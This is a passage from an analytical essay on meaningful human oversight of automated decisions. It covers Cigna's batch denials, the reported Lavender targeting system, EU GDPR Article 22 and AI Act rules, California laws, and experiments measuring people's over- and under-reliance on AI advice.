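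The reasons can belong to designers, legislators or policymakers rather than the person at the screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that people may disagree about whose reasons are relevant and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends.

The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. The condition is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car by the time of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight that the collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he fails to check, he may be responsible for a crash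 he could no longer prevent. If he was not at fault, the designers or inspectors may be responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to look at each case. A ministry that has tested its benefits software, understands the software's limits and answers for its results could have meaningful control even if no officer reads a file. This fits the previous section's conclusion that someone should be responsible for each *kind* of decision. But the four tests concern whether a particular person decided a particular case, and the ministry's control over the software does not show that the officer who signed the letter decided the case.

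The theory is also hard to apply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open how reliably a system has to track reasons, suggesting only a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Tracing can also fail unnoticed if an engineer at the software company understands the model and a ministry lawyer understands the ministry's responsibility, but nobody understands both.

### Denials, targets and diagnoses

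In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, which flagged tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for a patient's diagnosis, and they signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment.

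The four tests apply whether or not PxDx counts as AI. The doctors were qualified and could have refused to sign, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Doctors elsewhere in the company may also have been penalized for reading slowly. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who reviewed cases that nurses had prepared, told ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in 2024 that her managers had threatened to fire her over her pace. Cigna said it expected its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently.

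In batch denials, the people who wrote the list of acceptable tests made the decision, and they should answer for it. Some tests may never be justified for a certain diagnosis. In those cases reading each file adds nothing, and a company can reasonably apply a sound rule by machine. But a doctor's signature implies that a doctor considered this patient, who might be an exception to the rule.

The second case involves far higher stakes and less certain evidence. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that, according to six unnamed intelligence officers, marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military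 denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal criteria.

If the sources are right, the reviews were too narrow as well as too hasty. According to the report, the army approved wide use of the system after checking a sample of several hundred targets and finding it about 90% accurate. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked would be errors. Checking only a person's sex would catch the women among them but miss every wrongly marked man, however long the check took. On this account, whoever approved the system chose to accept the remaining errors and is more responsible for them than the officer who had 20 seconds to review a target.

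Speed makes such arrangements more likely. The Straits Times column on final human decisions notes that AI can greatly increase the number of potential targets, even when people formally approve each one, and can shorten the process from hours to minutes or seconds. An army that keeps the same number of reviewers will then have less time for each target.

A doctor who reads the AI's answer first, studies the scan for ten minutes and then agrees is harder to classify. She has time, training and the power to disagree. She may have reached the view she would have reached alone, or the AI's answer may have shaped what she looked for. She may not know which, and the experiments on automation bias described in the next section give reasons for concern.

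She can change her mind because of the AI and still be the one deciding. If it points to a shadow she had overlooked and she can see that the shadow matters, she has used her judgment, just as she would after a colleague's remark. Whether she is following the evidence or the AI depends on whether she would have noticed and disagreed if the scan had been different but the AI's answer the same. No single case can settle this, but a hospital can learn something by comparing her results across many cases, including some in which the AI is wrong.

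### Where EU law draws the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision rests on contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

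The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who does nothing. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, warned British MPs of a "human dummy rubber-stamping decisions" to get around the rules, in the Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). European data-protection regulators had anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which require oversight to be more than a token gesture and to be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

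Two companies can also split a decision between them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

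The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges relied on the fact that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, says the judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if people don't invoke it.

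So the court considered the effect of the score rather than who had formal authority. That is close to the outcome test, but agreement between scores and decisions is imperfect evidence. A loan officer who studies every file may still refuse nearly everyone with a poor score because the score is accurate. An article on Mondaq notes that the ruling leaves open what "draws strongly" means in practice. One sensible test would be to compare the lender's decisions with those its staff would make before seeing the score. According to Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to consider whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring.

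Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft by member states had dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

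The EU AI Act of 2024 sets more detailed conditions for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act generally treats systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, but it does not cover military systems.

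These duties cover much of what the tests of information and competence require. But they set no minimum time for a review, so an officer who is fully aware of automation bias can still have only 2.4 minutes per file.

These duties also do not apply yet. They were due to apply to high-risk uses such as benefits and hiring from August 2026, but the AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus delayed them until 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported a deal on the AI part in May. Lawmakers adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the same publisher's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. It entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's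 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

British law has diverged from EU law since Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", which describes the problem better than "solely" does. But the Act also relaxes the restrictions on such decisions. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act makes it easier to make automated decisions about people without their consent.

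### Human review in the United States

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must drop the system's output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

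The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the result. Employees can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used. If someone shows in a legal proceeding that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 for each violation.

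SB 947 improves on a simple ban on AI-only decisions because having a person present isn't enough to comply. But the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", which will probably lead to lawsuits, according to The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. It also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system records a worker as idle because her scanner was broken. A manager who checks the scanner log will see the same error. Finding the mistake would take other evidence, such as an interview with her supervisor, which the law allows but doesn't require.

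The law is a narrower version of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. The earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and would usually have required employers to give notice before using a system, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill required businesses to give notice about even the most innocuous tools, HR Dive reported.

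California's privacy regulations come closer to the four tests. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions, in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement takes a system outside this definition only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions cover competence, information and power, but the regulations don't say how much time a reviewer should have, and they don't protect a reviewer who often disagrees with the output.

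California has separate rules for medicine. Since January 2025, SB 1120 has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make health insurers' decisions about medical necessity, and has barred AI from denying care on that basis. A newer law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

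The United States has no general federal right to human review of automated decisions, but some federal programmes have their own rules. In Medicare Advantage, which provides private insurance for older and disabled people, a physician or other appropriate professional must review any denial made on medical grounds, and the plan must consider the individual patient's circumstances. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to provide human oversight and operator training for their own "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. A system can count as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards by adding a nominal reviewer.

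States including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana have built frameworks for public-sector AI that use inventories, impact assessments and human-review requirements. Spatola regards these as real progress but warns that policymakers may mistake a human's presence for human judgment.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, made the most sustained criticism of these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and compared the assumptions behind them with research on how people use such systems. He concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight the policies require.

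Green also concluded that these policies can make matters worse by legitimising faulty or controversial systems. Under a human-review rule, a ministry that wants to use unreliable fraud software can promise that an officer will catch the errors, instead of having to defend the software itself. The promise helps the ministry get approval even if officers can't catch the errors, and the officer may later take the blame, a problem that a later section examines.

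This is a serious objection to rules that require only that a person be involved. The Cigna doctors were licensed physicians, so a rule requiring a physician's signature would not have stopped them from signing a denial every 1.2 seconds. The objection is weaker against rules that specify the conditions of review. A legislature can limit caseloads, guarantee access to original documents and forbid managers from penalising well-founded disagreement. Spatola proposes that agencies check whether scrutiny is realistic under time pressure, and test whether staff can still detect failures after using a system for a long time.

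Legislators can also require an office to show that its reviewers improve decisions, using a sample that independent experts have carefully judged. In the invented benefits office, the AI alone gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. Suppose officers correct 30 of the 60 errors that only they would catch, and wrongly overturn 16 of the 160 answers that only the AI gets right. The total rises to 914, so the review is worth having. If they instead correct only 10 errors and wrongly overturn 40 correct answers, the total falls to 870.

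Such a rule needs protection against gaming, because if the regulator only demands a minimum number of overrides, officers can meet it by overturning cases at random. The sample also has to include the kinds of error that matter most, since a review that improves decisions on average may still miss wrongful refusals to people with unusual circumstances.

Green's proposal is close to this reply. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both to democratic review before adopting the system. He and the defenders of better-written duties can therefore agree that oversight needs evidence, but they still have to settle what happens when the evidence is poor. If an office can keep using its software after tests show that officers don't catch its errors, the oversight rule still gives the software undeserved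 legitimacy. A duty about results answers Green's criticism only if it requires the office to change the system or stop using it after a failed test.

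## What over-reliance is and how experiments measure it

An office that must show that its reviewers catch errors first has to define which errors count. An officer who follows wrong advice has over-relied on it only if her own judgment would have been right or a feasible check would have revealed the error. If she and the software both accept a payslip forged so well that no officer could have spotted the forgery, the decision is wrong, but she has not over-relied on the software.

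Over-reliance is a behavior, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust. For example, an officer with 2.4 minutes per file may follow software she thinks is poor. Asking staff how much they trust a system therefore doesn't reveal how often they follow its mistakes.

Automation bias is a tendency that can lead to over-reliance, but over-reliance can also have other causes, such as a manager who punishes overrides. Complacency is a failure to monitor. An officer who stops opening the original documents because the software has been right for months is complacent, even in a week when the software makes no mistakes. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*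 (2026) summarizes their review as finding that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to think about.

Justified deference is harder to separate from over-reliance. In the invented benefits office, the AI is right in 160 of the 220 disagreements, or 73%. An officer with no other information does best by following it every time, but she will then give up a right answer in 60 cases. Each of those counts as over-reliance even though her policy was sensible, because the term describes what happened in a case and doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Deference is justified when a person has good reason to think the advice is more reliable than her own judgment and no practical check would reveal the exceptions. If the officer can open the original payslip with one click, she isn't justified in deferring without checking it.

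### Errors of commission and omission

People who rely on automation make two types of error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes them with terms from earlier work by Linda Skitka and colleagues. In an error of *commission*, a person adopts a wrong output without examining it critically, as when an officer refuses a family because the software misread a payslip. In an error of *omission*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an officer overlooks a missing medical letter that the software also missed.

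Omissions are harder to count. If a family appeals, the file will show that the software recommended refusal, but not what the software overlooked. Useful software can also cause omissions. If it usually lists three discrepancies in a file, an officer may check those three carefully and never look for a fourth. The experiments below mostly measure commission, so they probably miss some over-reliance.

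### Four outcomes and two rates

To tell whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what that person thought before. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that Max Schemmer and colleagues developed for this purpose. A participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and may then revise the answer. When the first answer and the advice agree, researchers can't tell whether the participant relied on the AI, because the participant might have kept that answer anyway. When they differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes.

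The table applies them to two officers in the invented office, one who accepts all of the AI's advice and one who accepts half of it in each kind of disagreement.

| First judgment | AI advice | What the officer does | Outcome | Accepts everything | Accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance | 0 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 60 | 30 |
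| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Under-reliance | 0 | 80 |

Two rates summarise the table:

- *s* is the share of right first judgments that a person keeps when the AI is wrong.
- *r* is the share of wrong first judgments that a person corrects when the AI is right. (This *r* has nothing to do with the ratio of harms in the argument about aims.)

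Schemmer and colleagues call these rates relative self-reliance (*s*) and relative AI reliance (*r*). The officer who accepts everything has *s* = 0/60 = 0 and *r* = 160/160 = 1. The officer who accepts half has *s* = 30/60 = 0.5 and *r* = 80/160 = 0.5. Perfectly appropriate reliance would make both rates 1. The number of right decisions also depends on how common each kind of disagreement is, which the next section examines.

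For both officers, *s* and *r* add up to 1. The same is true of anyone who accepts a fixed share *a* of the advice regardless of its quality, since *r* is then *a* and *s* is 1 − *a*. The officer who accepts half the advice could get the same rates by tossing a coin, so her rates don't show that she judges advice better than her colleague does. A sum above 1 means the person follows good advice more often than bad.

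Many researchers instead use an older measure of over-reliance, the share of all wrong advice that ends in a wrong final answer. This measure can include errors that the AI didn't influence. If an officer never looks at the AI's advice and is wrong in 40 of the 100 cases in which the AI is wrong, it gives her an over-reliance rate of 40%, while her *s* is correctly 1. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older measure and ten used Schemmer's, so percentages from different papers often can't be compared.

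The rate *s* has weaknesses too. It leaves out the 40 cases in which the officer and the AI are both wrong, even if opening one document would have exposed the mistake. It also counts a lucky guess as a right judgment. Asking for a first answer may itself change what people do next. An officer who has already written "grant" has a view to defend, but she might never have formed one if the file had opened with "refuse" on the screen. Twenty of the 22 papers included a design that collected a first answer, so their results may be too favourable for offices where the advice comes first.

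### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, in which the researchers set the AI's accuracy. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles in which a tempting but wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

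Some participants had a ChatGPT window beside the puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer, 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, 14 points less (15 in the paper's abstract).

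Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working out their own. They contrast it with using a calculator or satellite navigation, where people hand over a limited task and keep thinking.

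The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed an answer for the worse, because some participants who followed its wrong answers would have been wrong without it. Those answers were the mistakes people tend to make anyway, and participants without the chatbot missed more than half of the puzzles. Nobody with access to the chatbot recorded a first answer, so *s* and *r* can't be calculated directly.

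The averages allow a rough estimate of *s*. Because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random, participants with the chatbot would probably also have solved about 45.8% of the puzzles alone. If the chatbot's wrong answers never led anyone to a right one, people with access to them lost 14.3 of every 45.8 correct answers they would otherwise have given, or about three in ten. That makes *s* about 0.7 across all the puzzles, including those on which people didn't consult the chatbot. It was presumably lower on the puzzles where they did.

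Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Participants who had it rated their confidence at an average of 77%, compared with 65% among those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. This matters because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Correct advice therefore made up for much of the lost time. Once participants had asked for advice, the limit didn't make them clearly more likely to follow it when it was bad. They followed bad advice in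 72% of cases with the limit and 75% without.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% among participants without payment or feedback. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 31% to 46%. Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their results don't show which helped.

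Payment and feedback helped people solve more puzzles in every condition, including without a chatbot, where the share solved rose from 42% to 64%. Compared with having no chatbot, a wrong one therefore lowered the share solved by about 12 points without payment and feedback and 19 points with them. The unaided figures rest on a single puzzle per person, so the difference between those two drops may be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from bad advice.

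### Doctors and other reviewers

Experience and training might protect people whose jobs require judgement from over-relying on AI. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described a randomised trial to test this with ChatGPT-4o. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all been trained in AI and could choose whether to consult the recommendations. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other group's had none. Diagnostic scores averaged about 73% in the group given faulty recommendations and 85% in the other.

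That gap doesn't measure over-reliance by itself, because the comparison group received good advice rather than none. Some doctors given faulty advice may have scored lower only because they lacked that help. The trial supports the weaker conclusion that trained doctors did not fully compensate for bad advice.

An experiment on mammograms has the same limitation but found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better when the suggestion was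 wrong, but their accuracy still dropped from 82% to 46%.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded doctors' first answers, so they could calculate both rates. They gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the doctors saw an AI's answer with the guidelines, textbook passages or case reports it cited. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then revise their own. The AI made its own mistakes, and the counts imply it was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or one in eight.

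When the doctors were initially wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its advice in 110 of 171 cases, so *r* was 64%. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases, so *s* was 65%. The two rates add up to 1.29, so the doctors could to some extent tell good advice from bad.

The doctors seem to have done so largely by looking at the citations. When they thought no source supported the AI's answer, they kept a right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23, giving up their own answer 65% of the time when the AI was wrong. They switched to the AI's answer only slightly more often, 77% of the time, when it was right. The sources were meant to help doctors check the AI, but a source that appeared to support a wrong answer made the check misleading.

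With only 23 cases, the true value of *s* could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive citations at random. They told the doctors to judge the sources separately from the answer, but a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 expert pathologists, who examine tissue for disease, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction beside them. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, experts who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer that matched its wrong advice. In 29 others, experts corrected an earlier mistake when the AI's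 advice was correct.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. The denominator is all 560 assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so this rate isn't 1 − *s*. The share of right judgments that bad advice overturned must be higher. But people's estimates vary from day to day, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have happened anyway, particularly in images close to the threshold.

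The pathologists' estimates also make it possible to measure partial influence. *Weight of advice* is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI prediction of 40% and settles on 30% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found a weight of 0.44 for the AI's prediction and 0.55 for the expert's first estimate. With a 10-second limit per image, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.50. Nineteen right judgments turned wrong in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the limit, up from 19 without it.

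The effort of reviewing AI suggestions also seems to affect how much people rely on them, even when nobody is in a hurry. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the second International AI Safety Report cites, tested this in an experiment where 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. Having to explain every override in writing also gives reviewers an incentive to accept the AI's suggestions.

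Participants with favourable attitudes to AI also missed more errors than sceptics did. Shaw and Nave found that people with greater trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers. Trust can therefore help predict over-reliance, though it isn't a measure of over-reliance. But neither team assigned attitudes at random, so making people more sceptical wouldn't necessarily make them better at finding errors.

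### From the laboratory to the office

These experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can lead people to answers they would not otherwise have given. They don't show how often this happens at work, which depends on how often the AI is wrong, what is at stake and whether people can check its answers.

The frequency of harmful switches is the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong, multiplied by 1 − *s*. In the invented office, that share is 60 in 1,000. If officers kept right answers as often as the dermatology doctors did, they would give up about 21 correct decisions per 1,000. If the AI made such errors a tenth as often, they would give up about two. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, which is far too often for a system in real use. Experiments like theirs therefore tend to overstate how many mistakes advice causes in practice.

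*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with a far better system. Its predictions were wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to the patient's potential detriment in 12 observations, which is 0.2% of the total but 10% of those where the AI was wrong. The overall figure is low partly because the pathologists resisted bad advice and partly because the AI rarely gave any.

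A value of *s* measured with an unreliable system may not hold for a reliable one. People who see an error every few minutes have a reason to stay alert, while an officer who hasn't seen one for months may stop looking. A better AI could therefore lead to fewer mistakes overall even if its users become worse at catching those that remain. Short experiments can't test this, because the effects build up over months.

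The pattern of an AI's errors also affects how well people judge when to rely on it. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants found it harder to judge when to rely on a version of the AI trained on data with too many dengue cases. Their reliance on the version trained on balanced data became more appropriate over time. An officer may therefore learn to distrust software that makes occasional obvious mistakes, but not software that is slightly biased towards refusal in every hard case.

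The stakes in most experiments are low. A wrong answer to a puzzle cost Shaw and Nave's participants nothing, or at most 20 cents and a lottery entry, and the doctors in the dermatology study were not treating real patients. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they examined used lay people or online workers, often on tasks that had little to do with what they knew. Professionals with real patients would presumably take more care, as the effects of payment and feedback suggest.

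Taking more care doesn't always stop people from accepting bad advice, even when real patients bear the consequences. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings. When the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%. Nobody recorded what the clinicians would have thought without the machine, so the study doesn't measure *s*.

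In one respect, though, puzzle experiments may understate the problem, because their answers are often much easier to check than answers at work. Anyone can test the bat-and-ball answer in seconds, since a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat add up to $1.20, yet most people who consulted the chatbot that gave wrong answers still adopted them. By contrast, a radiologist has no quick calculation that confirms a mammogram reading, and an officer may need a week to get a letter from a hospital. People defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

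Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". If a system is statistically better than its user, as it may be in assessing risks from large amounts of data, deferring to it can be the best choice. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw said that turning off thought can be good in many situations, but that he did not want it in high-stakes fields such as education and health care. That distinction is too simple, because high stakes make it more harmful both to follow a bad answer and to reject a good one.

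The word "surrender" may also overstate how unreasonably participants behaved. Those in the first experiment had no reason to suspect that someone had tampered with ChatGPT, and they earned nothing extra for being right. The chatbot was also right half the time, about as often as they were (46%). The behavior of participants who received payment and feedback is harder to defend. They solved 64% of the puzzles without help, and seeing whether each answer was right gave them evidence that they should check the chatbot's advice. They still followed 58% of the wrong advice they asked for.

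### Under-reliance and algorithm aversion

The opposite error, under-reliance, is to reject right advice and keep a wrong judgment, and its rate is 1 − *r*. People who worry about automation bias can easily overlook it, because the resulting wrong decision looks like an ordinary human mistake.

In the dermatology study, under-reliance was the more common error. The doctors gave up 17 right answers when the AI was wrong, but kept 61 wrong ones when it was right. The rates of the two errors were almost identical, at about 35%, but the AI was right in most disagreements, so the doctors had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Similarly, the pathologists moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in only 67 of their 560 assessments, and Rosbach and colleagues thought they seemed reluctant to accept contrary advice whether or not it was correct.

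An earlier trial suggests that such reluctance can keep doctors from benefiting from a model that outperforms them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

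Some of them probably rejected good answers. Others may never have received them, because they asked the model a narrow question instead of giving it the whole case. The scores don't separate these explanations. Only rejecting good answers counts as under-reliance as *r* measures it, and poor questions need a different remedy.

*Algorithm aversion* is one possible cause of under-reliance. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015 for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. This can be unreasonable if people make more mistakes without the algorithm. Suppose a benefits officer makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases and the AI makes 100. If she sees the AI make an absurd error, she should stop using it only if the error reveals something about its reliability that its overall record doesn't, for example that it fails whenever an applicant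 has two employers.

Shaw and Nave note that other researchers have found the reverse. In structured tasks, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. Both findings can be true, since people may start with a high opinion of an algorithm and lose it when they see a mistake. The same officer could then over-rely on new software in January and under-rely on it in March, even if its accuracy had not changed.

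This makes a general warning about AI a risky response to over-reliance. Suppose a warning leads the officer who accepted everything to reject a random tenth of the advice that contradicts her. She keeps 6 right answers that she would have given up, but also 16 wrong ones that the AI would have corrected. Her *s* rises to 0.1 and her *r* falls to 0.9, so she is no better at telling good advice from bad. To improve, she has to reject wrong advice more often than right advice, which requires some evidence about each case.

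## Whether people with AI advice decide better than AI or people alone

An officer who can sometimes tell good advice from bad may still do worse with the AI's help than the AI would alone. In the invented benefits office, she gets 800 of 1,000 cases right alone and the AI gets 900. If the two together get 850 right, the advice has helped her, but the office would have made 50 fewer mistakes by letting the AI decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses the term *human augmentation* when the pair does better than the person alone, and *human-AI synergy* only when the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

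Where the law requires a person to decide, the AI can't decide alone, so the relevant comparison is between people with AI advice and people without it (augmentation). But an office that wants to know whether the person's involvement improves the decisions has to compare the person and AI together with the AI alone.

### The condition for a joint gain

Assume that the officer never changes an answer the AI agrees with, so only the 220 disagreements matter. She keeps a share *s* of the 60 right answers that the AI contradicts, and corrects a share *r* of her 160 wrong ones. The number of cases the pair gets right is:

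740 + 60*s* + 160*r*

This beats the AI's 900 only if 60*s* + 160*r* is greater than 160, or equivalently:

60*s* > 160(1 − *r*)

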